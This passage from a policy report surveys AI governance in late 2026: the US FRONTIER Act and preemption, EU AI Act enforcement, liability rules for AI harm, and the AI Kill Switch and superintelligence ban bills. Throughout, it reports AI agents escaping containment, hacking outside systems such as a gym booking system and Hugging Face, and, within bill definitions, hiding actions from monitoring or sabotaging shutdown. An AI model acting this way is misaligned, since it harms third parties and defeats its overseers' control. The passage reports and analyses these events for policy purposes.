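The best argument against preemption is that states have acted while Congress has not, and that a federal law could quickly become outdated. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the conference. He was criticising the three-year limit in the June draft, but his argument applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act, whose ban on state rules would be permanent. If developers started using AI in some new and dangerous way, states couldn't require audits or reports about the catastrophic risks, even if Congress did nothing.

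The ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, but companies would have a year before they had to publish a federal framework or hire an auditor, and longer before they needed an IVO. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" but said state laws should remain until their federal replacements were ready. Delaying the ban would close this gap at little cost to companies, because the largest already comply with California's law.

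### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by 9 September. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Neither chamber had passed it by early December.

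By then the sponsors increasingly disagreed. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Under the new version, the federal rules would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes.

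The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The July text has no duty specific to such work. A developer might mention the work in its summaries of internal-use risk, but only if it judged that it created a catastrophic risk.

A federal floor would answer most of the states' objections but give companies less of the uniformity they want. Someone would also have to decide which law is stricter, and the answer may vary from clause to clause. California's incident rules are weaker than those in the July text, so the federal rules would replace them. The Illinois audit covers fewer companies than the federal one but examines more of what each company does. If courts compared whole laws, they might have to choose one, whereas comparing single provisions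 could leave companies following parts of both.

Representative Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, said he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones, and was drafting his own that would allow them to, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Vedomosti said the legislation included $100 million a year for a federal AI standards centre. The FRONTIER Act does not include that funding, which suggests that the newspaper meant the broader June draft.

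Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, which makes a federal floor more likely, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will expire, and Trahan would have to reintroduce hers.

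## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union already has a single set of binding rules for frontier developers, similar to what the FRONTIER Act's sponsors first proposed for the United States. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office. The rules cover any company, wherever it is based, that puts such a model on the EU market.

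### A late addition to the Act

The Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It had no rules for general-purpose models. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a commentary on the Act, links the later addition of these rules to the rapid spread of generative AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the negotiations were well under way.

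The new rules nearly failed in November 2023, a few weeks before the final deal, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties with codes of conduct. They worried that binding duties would hold back European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The compromise kept the duties binding, reserved the strictest for the most capable models, and let companies use a code of practice to show that they comply. It also kept the Act's original design as a product law, under which most obligations depend on a company placing something on the market.

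### One provider, step by step

Suppose a company called Cedar, with an annual turnover of €40 billion, plans to train a model using 3 × 10^25 operations and sell access to it in Europe.

Cedar has some duties whatever the model's size. It must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk, as Arab48 explains in an October 2026 account of the rules.

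Cedar's model took more than 10^25 operations to train, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. Cedar must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that the model isn't dangerous despite its size, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with an equivalent impact. It can update the threshold without a new law, a power the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not give the US Energy Secretary. The Commission estimated in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, well above Heim and Koessler's estimate.

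Cedar must then test the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user would, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack. These systemic risks go beyond those in California's law. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

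The Act describes these duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts wrote the code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. If Cedar signs, it must write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and normally send the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risk is acceptable before releasing it.

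These documents go mainly to the AI Office, which must keep trade secrets confidential, whereas California relies more on publication. The European approach gives journalists and competitors less to compare, but a company can be franker with an official than with the public. It also lets the AI Office question whether the framework is good enough, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do.

Cedar must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The code sets deadlines for a first report: two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks and stolen model weights, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could be reportable even if nobody was hurt, though it probably wouldn't meet California's definition.

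### Signing the code or staying out

Signing the code is voluntary. If a company with a systemic-risk model neither follows an approved code nor meets a European technical standard, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses (Article 55, in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). If Cedar refused to sign, it would have to work out its own method and persuade the Commission that the method was good enough.

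Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Meta's complaint has some basis. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Article 55 requires only that the developer evaluate the model. The expectation of outside testers comes from the code, which allows exceptions. A company that hasn't signed the code could argue that good internal testing is enough.

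### The Commission's powers and the size of its fines

The Commission usually starts with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases", quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

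The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, or that doesn't properly supply what it asks for. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For Cedar, that comes to:

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The table compares this with the American penalties, treating a euro as equal to a dollar.

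| Law | Maximum penalty | Amount for Cedar | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1.2 billion | 3% |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 1 million | 0.0025% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a later violation | 3 million | 0.0075% |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day | 365 million for one violation lasting a year | 0.9% |

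California would have to prove 1,200 separate violations to reach the European maximum. This comparison slightly overstates the strength of the EU's rules, because actual fines depend on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the Commission hasn't yet imposed one under these rules. But a penalty that grows with the company is much more likely to influence a large developer than a flat sum.

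The maximum fine can also be harsh on a small company. It is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with sales of €10 million could in theory owe more than a year's revenue.

For a large company, losing access to the market might hurt more than the fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber big fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He argues that an order to stop using a system until it complies could be more disruptive than a fine.

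### August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stopped people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. A separate set of requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). That figure, which has often appeared in coverage of the summer's incidents, is the number of companies asked about copyright, not safety.

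The Commission at first refused to name the recipients. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Euronews reported that the two American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient (summarised in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

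On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more questions, this time about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

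Unnamed sources told Bloomberg on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). California had already sued OpenAI. The Commission had moved more slowly, but it had received incident reports and could compel the companies to answer follow-up questions.

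### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Any case over the summer's incidents will have to address the Act's research exemption. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. The main model in the Hugging Face intrusion was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

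A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This reading is awkward because a risk assessment is meant to prevent an escape, and a duty that starts only after one can't have required better containment beforehand.

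A stronger argument relies on the company's duties instead of the escaped model. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in Europe, and Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may come from developing them as well as from selling or using them. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar approach, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could reply that Article 55 covers only models that meet the Act's definition, which an unreleased research model doesn't. The EU's courts may have to decide. If they side with the companies, Europe's rules will have much the same gap as American bills whose duties begin at deployment.

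### The burden on European firms

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year delay to key parts of the Act, including the model rules. They argued that unclear and overlapping regulation was making it harder for Europe to compete.

A year later, the companies got part of what they wanted. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 (William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026)). But it left the main duties for general-purpose models in place, and enforcement of these began on 2 August 2026 as planned. The general-purpose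 rules therefore came into force before the high-risk rules, although the first draft centred on high-risk uses and had no rules for general-purpose models.

The complaint about burdens is weaker for the rules on general-purpose models than for the Act as a whole. Most European firms use models built by other companies. The Act entitles firms that build products on those models to information from the developer, and lets them complain to the Commission if the developer breaks the rules. The systemic-risk duties mostly affect large American and Chinese companies.

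Mistral is an exception, and there could be others. If Heim and Koessler's cost estimates are roughly right, a well-funded start-up could afford a training run above 10^25 operations and would then have the same safety duties as Google. Raising the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues proposed, would make this less likely.

### Whether the rules are strong enough

Other critics think Europe has done too little. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say it leaves people "unprotected" during research and testing. They also object that the Commission dropped a planned law on AI liability. Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose" and says the Commission can enforce them from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

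Benifei also doubts that the AI Office has enough people. It employs about 125, and its evaluation unit had 36 in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the forecast of 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028 is right, a unit of that size would have roughly three to nine models per person. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the AI Office, and the office can concentrate on the most capable models, but neither would make up for a shortage of people who can test them.

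That shortage matters because the AI Office depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. In November, civil society organisations, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check those claims, such as how much computation a developer has used and what its tests found. They also wanted the Commission to use its full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they argued that this would benefit European companies too.

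More staff wouldn't solve every problem of access. It took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, and an unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Opening cases against American companies could also worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target them. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from Europe, but the same model could still break into a European company's systems from servers in the United States.

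## Liability for harm caused by AI

Fines under the European and state laws go to governments and don't compensate the victims of an accident. Liability makes whoever is legally responsible pay the victims, which also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the surest way to make AI safe was to hold its creators liable. But it isn't clear that existing law makes them liable when an AI agent acts on its own.

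### One break-in under three rules

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. Suppose a company called Elm developed the model behind such an agent, a start-up called Fern built that model into a scheduling app, and the break-in cost the gym $200,000 in repairs and lost bookings. The customer never asked the agent to hack anything.

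Under negligence law, the gym would have to show that Elm or Fern owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a loss that the law recognises. Elm might be liable if its own tests had shown the model breaking through logins and it had sold the model anyway. Fern might be liable if it had put no limits on which systems the agent could enter. If both had been careful, the gym would bear the loss. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the gym might struggle to recover the value of its lost bookings.

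Strict liability applies whether or not the developer took care. If developers were strictly liable for their agents' break-ins, Elm would have to pay even if it had tested the model thoroughly. The gym would only have to prove that Elm's model had caused the damage. Courts already apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

Product liability applies to companies that make or sell defective products, and it combines the other two rules. A manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defect, but to prove that a design is defective, the victim often has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. The gym might argue that Elm should have made the agent ask permission before getting around a login. The gym wouldn't need to be Elm's customer, but it would have to persuade the court that an AI model is a product. The Future of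 Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, says courts are unsure whether it is. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to go ahead.

| Rule | What the gym must prove | Who pays the $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Elm or Fern was careless, and this caused the loss | Whoever was careless, or the gym itself if neither was |
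| Strict liability for developers | Elm's model caused the loss | Elm |
| Product liability | The model is a product, it was defective, and the defect caused the loss | Elm and perhaps Fern, or the gym itself if there was no defect |

### When nobody intended the break-in

If a human employee of Fern had hacked the gym while doing his job, Fern might have had to pay, because employers are responsible for many wrongs their staff commit at work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this rule applies only when the employee has committed a legal wrong. An AI agent has no legal duties to break, so the rule may not help the gym.

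The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims sue, but it requires intent. No court has decided how to establish intent when a program acts without a human, according to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) thinks a company could be liable for recklessness if it disables a model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. That is plausible, but the clause the firm relies on covers reckless damage only when someone entered a computer intentionally. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thinks an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

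Several companies may be able to blame one another even when someone is clearly at fault. Meta said one of its models hacked another company because Irregular, an outside firm testing the model, had accidentally given it internet access. Experts at an October 2026 panel said liability was also harder to establish when several parties had modified an open-source model (Keith (2026), in *Panel*).

Contracts can move the cost again. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If Elm used such terms, the gym could still sue Elm, because the gym never signed the contract. But Elm could try to recover any damages from Fern, which is much less able to test or fix the model.

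### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would declare AI systems to be products. It has no compute threshold, and its definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. A developer would be liable for:

- careless design
- inadequate instructions or warnings
- breaking an express promise about the product
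- selling or distributing a product whose defect makes it unreasonably dangerous.

Strict liability applies only to the last of these, where the developer pays even if it "exercised all possible care". For careless design, the victim must normally show that a reasonable alternative design existed. But a court could infer a defect from the incident itself if that kind of incident usually results from one. This would help the gym, which can't inspect Elm's model.

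Fern would normally owe nothing unless it had substantially modified the model or deliberately misused it. But if Elm was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, Fern could have to pay whatever Elm would have owed. This would protect victims, though it could ruin a small business that did nothing wrong. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

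The gym might not be able to sue under the bill. Its headings mention harm to businesses, but the clause on who may sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general. The person who lost a place in the gym class could sue but would have little to claim. Courts would also judge defects as of the time of "sale or distribution", so the bill fits poorly with a model that only its developer uses, such as the main one in the Hugging Face intrusion.

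The bill would apply to new lawsuits even if the harm occurred before it became law, which could be unfair to defendants, according to National Law Review. A retroactive rule can compensate past victims, though it comes too late to have made developers more careful. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, has very similar liability rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Despite its name, the draft is hard to reconcile with the administration's opposition to new AI rules.

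### The 2026 proposals on AI agents

On 1 October 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill on hacking by AI agents. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Both could face criminal as well as civil liability, and Murphy said the heads of big AI companies could go to prison.

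Hawley's bill is more lenient than his summary of his approach, "if you break it, you pay for it". If Elm had used reasonable safeguards, it would owe the gym nothing, even though its agent had done the damage.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is closer to Hawley's slogan. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports, so Elm would probably have to pay. Trahan released it as a draft in early October. Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act would instead let verified agents use major online platforms on behalf of consumers.

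RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the Hawley–Murphy bill to making a carmaker pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. The comparison works when a user deliberately tells an agent to hack someone, but not in the gym's case, where the customer asked for nothing illegal and the agent chose the method. RedState also argues that heavy penalties would slow American companies in their race with China. That is a real drawback, but without liability the gym and other victims would bear the losses caused by the companies moving faster.

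### Europe's withdrawn directive and American shields

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

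The EU has a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It makes companies strictly liable for defective software, including AI, but only individuals can claim compensation under it. A European business, such as a gym, would therefore have to rely on national law to recover its own losses.

Some American proposals would limit developers' liability. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes state frameworks with safe harbours for companies that follow risk-management practices such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Early versions of California's SB 813 would have let developers use a certificate from a private body as a defence in court. A federal framework summarised by The Fulcrum would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and it includes a warning to Congress against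 open-ended liability.

A safe harbour gives companies a reason to adopt good practices, and they know in advance which standard to meet. But once Elm had met the listed standard, it would have less reason to fix a danger that the standard missed, and the gym would bear more of the risk. This drawback is serious for frontier models because their dangers may change faster than the standards.

### Why liability fails for very large harms

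The Future of Life Institute has also drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. Developers couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own, a defence California has barred since January 2026. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, but they still might not be fully compensated if the company lacked the money to pay.

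Suppose a model has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*, and its developer is worth *V*. The most the developer can lose is *V*, so:

expected payment = *p* × the smaller of *H* and *V*

If the harm is $1 trillion, the firm is worth $100 billion and the probability is 1 in 1,000:

expected payment = 1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million

expected harm = 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The firm therefore faces only a tenth of the cost it imposes on others. A $300 million safeguard that removed the danger completely would be well worth its price to society, but it would save the firm only $100 million in expected payments. The firm's calculation would be the same if the disaster were ten times worse.

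The incentive could be even weaker in practice. Much of an AI company's value comes from investors' expectations of future profits, which would probably collapse after a catastrophe, leaving less to pay damages. Victims might also be unable to prove what caused the harm. After an engineered pandemic, for example, they would have to show that a particular model had given the attacker crucial help.

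However, companies have reasons besides lawsuits to avoid killing people. Murphy's threat of prison also isn't limited by a firm's assets, because executives can't escape prison through bankruptcy. But prosecutors would have to prove the required state of mind, which is difficult when the executives didn't know what their agents were doing.

### Insurance, punitive damages and public cover

One answer is to make developers buy insurance. A policy covering the whole $1 trillion would have a fair premium of $1 billion, before the insurer's costs and profit. If the insurer charged less for a safer model, the savings could cover the cost of the $300 million safeguard.

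But an insurer's assets are limited too. If the developer bought $200 billion of cover in addition to its own $100 billion, the expected payment would rise to $300 million, still less than a third of the expected harm. Insurers would also struggle to set premiums, because they have no AI catastrophes to base them on. If they charged every developer the same, insurance could make developers less careful, and high premiums could keep small developers out of the market.

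Weil has proposed punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that show a developer risked a catastrophe. Punitive damages are payments beyond the victim's loss. Courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would allow them without either.

In the example above, $900 million of the expected harm lies beyond what the firm could pay. Suppose the same conduct also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. The punitive award needed to make up the difference would be:

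$900 million ÷ 1/10 = $9 billion

A firm worth $100 billion could pay that, so it would face the full $1 billion expected cost of its conduct, and the safeguard would be worth buying.

A court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, which is difficult. If it decided the chance was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award would fall to $900 million. The Supreme Court has said the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, so the gym's $200,000 loss might support less than $2 million in punitive damages. The scheme depends on victims suing, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI, according to The Indian Express. Some catastrophes may also happen without a near miss first.

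The October panel that Keith covered also discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Operators of large American reactors must each buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, they all contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law generally caps the industry's liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to pay for the rest.

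A similar scheme for AI would guarantee victims some money quickly. Developers would also have a reason to watch their rivals' safety, since they would share the bill for an accident. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If ten developers contributed $10 billion each, the fund would cover only a tenth of a $1 trillion disaster. Taxpayers would have to pay the rest, or victims would go without it.

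A cap could also make the incentive problem worse. If the firm in the example could lose no more than $16 billion, its expected payment would fall from $100 million to $16 million. The government could charge the firm for public cover, but would then need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, just as a private insurer would. The United States has never relied on Price-Anderson alone to prevent nuclear accidents. It also requires every commercial reactor to have a licence.

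### What courts and regulators need to know

A regulator that approves models before release must judge how dangerous they are and which safeguards are good enough, often with little evidence. Liability leaves more of these judgments to the developer, which knows its model best and can look for the cheapest way to make it safer. A court can wait until something has gone wrong and examine what happened, but it may then blame the developer for missing a danger that seemed obvious only afterwards.

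| Approach | Judgement needed before harm | Judgement needed after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A regulator decides whether the safeguards are adequate | A court decides whether the company broke the rules |
| Negligence | The developer decides which precautions are reasonable | A court decides who caused the harm, what it cost and whether they took reasonable care |
| Strict liability | The developer decides which precautions are worth their cost | A court decides who caused the harm and what it cost |
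| Compulsory insurance | An insurer estimates the chance and size of the harm | The insurer or a court decides whether the policy covers it |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer estimates the risk of both small and large accidents | A court also estimates how likely a catastrophe was |

Strict liability is attractive for harms like the gym's because it is the easiest rule for courts to apply. A court would not have to decide how much testing a frontier model needs, a question on which even specialist auditors lack agreed standards. Elm could factor the cost of occasional break-ins into its prices.

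For catastrophic harms, this advantage mostly disappears. Insurance, near-miss damages and public cover all require someone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Licensing is difficult because it requires the same kind of knowledge. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, which concerns chatbots and children, Nonnecke (2026) notes that courts provide remedies only after harm has occurred, and that Congress didn't leave car and toy safety to lawsuits alone.

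Liability and safety regulation can support each other. Under the AI LEAD Act, a model that broke a safety law would count as defective with respect to the risks the law was meant to reduce, so a court wouldn't have to invent its own standard. Following the law would count in a developer's favour, but wouldn't guarantee that it won the case. Incident reports and audits could also give victims evidence, if courts could obtain the confidential parts. But a developer worth $100 billion couldn't pay for a $1 trillion disaster, whereas an order to stop using a dangerous model doesn't depend on its developer's wealth.

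## Shutdown powers, a ban on superintelligence and proposed treaties

On 23 July 2026, the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to make sure that someone can switch off a dangerous AI system. Two months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would stop companies from building the most dangerous systems. Neither bill could stop a developer abroad, so some campaigners also want a treaty.

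### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that is about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The Act's duties apply to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or similar means and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

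The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to:

- stop the model from running
- cut off all users
- suspend particular accounts or kinds of use
- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Hospitals and power companies may come to depend on a model, so switching it off suddenly could itself cause harm.

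A company that sells access to a covered model would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The term includes the model hiding some of its actions from the company's monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. It also includes sabotaging a lawful shutdown, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order Hazel to take any proportionate action, including a full shutdown. Hazel would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating data, and warn its users. Officials would then check that it had obeyed.

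Hazel would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. Hazel could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. Disobeying could cost $20 million a day, about 15 times the average daily revenue of a company that only just met the $500 million test. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, whereas the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would lapse unless renewed.

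*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to slow or stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's wording is narrower, because the Secretary must find that an incident "has occurred". The power wouldn't cover a model that could help design a pathogen but hadn't yet been involved in an incident. But loss of control includes pursuing any goal that the developer or operator didn't intend, so the Secretary could often find an incident well before a disaster.

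The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion would probably have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, since it began as a test of OpenAI's models. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped. But the bill might still not apply, because it covers technology that a company makes available to others, and the main model was for internal use only.

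Lieu argues that the government needs clear rules because it has already had to improvise. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led to two Anthropic models going offline, after officials decided that the models' protections against cyberattacks were too weak. Export controls weren't designed for AI emergencies. But the episode also slightly weakens the case for the bill, since the government got the models taken offline without it. The bill would mainly add milder options and a procedure for appeals.

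### Copies the switch can't reach

A shutdown order, like the revocation of a licence, works only on computers that the developer controls. Anyone else with the model's weights and enough chips, including a thief, can run the model without contacting the developer and can delete any off switch built into the software around it.

If Hazel had published its weights, another American company running a copy would have the same duties only if it earned $500 million a year from the model. A university, a small business or a foreign government would not have those duties. The worst case is a model that has copied itself onto outside computers. In 2023, Altman wanted developers to test for this.

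The Secretary could widen the definitions by rule, taking account of how companies release weights. The wider definitions might cover more American hosts, but they wouldn't let anyone find a hidden copy or switch off one abroad. To prevent those copies from existing, a government would have to act before the model's release, or before its training.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders had already tried to slow AI development with a bill of 25 March, which proposed a moratorium on building new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The September bill deals with the models themselves and has four main parts.

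The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After the pause, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is the licensing system that Altman and several senators discussed in 2023, preceded by a pause. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

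Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets connected with the violation. The sponsors call this a "corporate death penalty". The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it unusable.

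With penalties like these, companies need to know exactly what is illegal. The sponsors and the press have described the target in several ways:

| Account | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September | AI that can "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so |
| Sponsors' announcement, 23 September | AI that "exceeds" humans across most domains |
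| Los Angeles Times, 23 September | AI that exceeds human cognitive ability |
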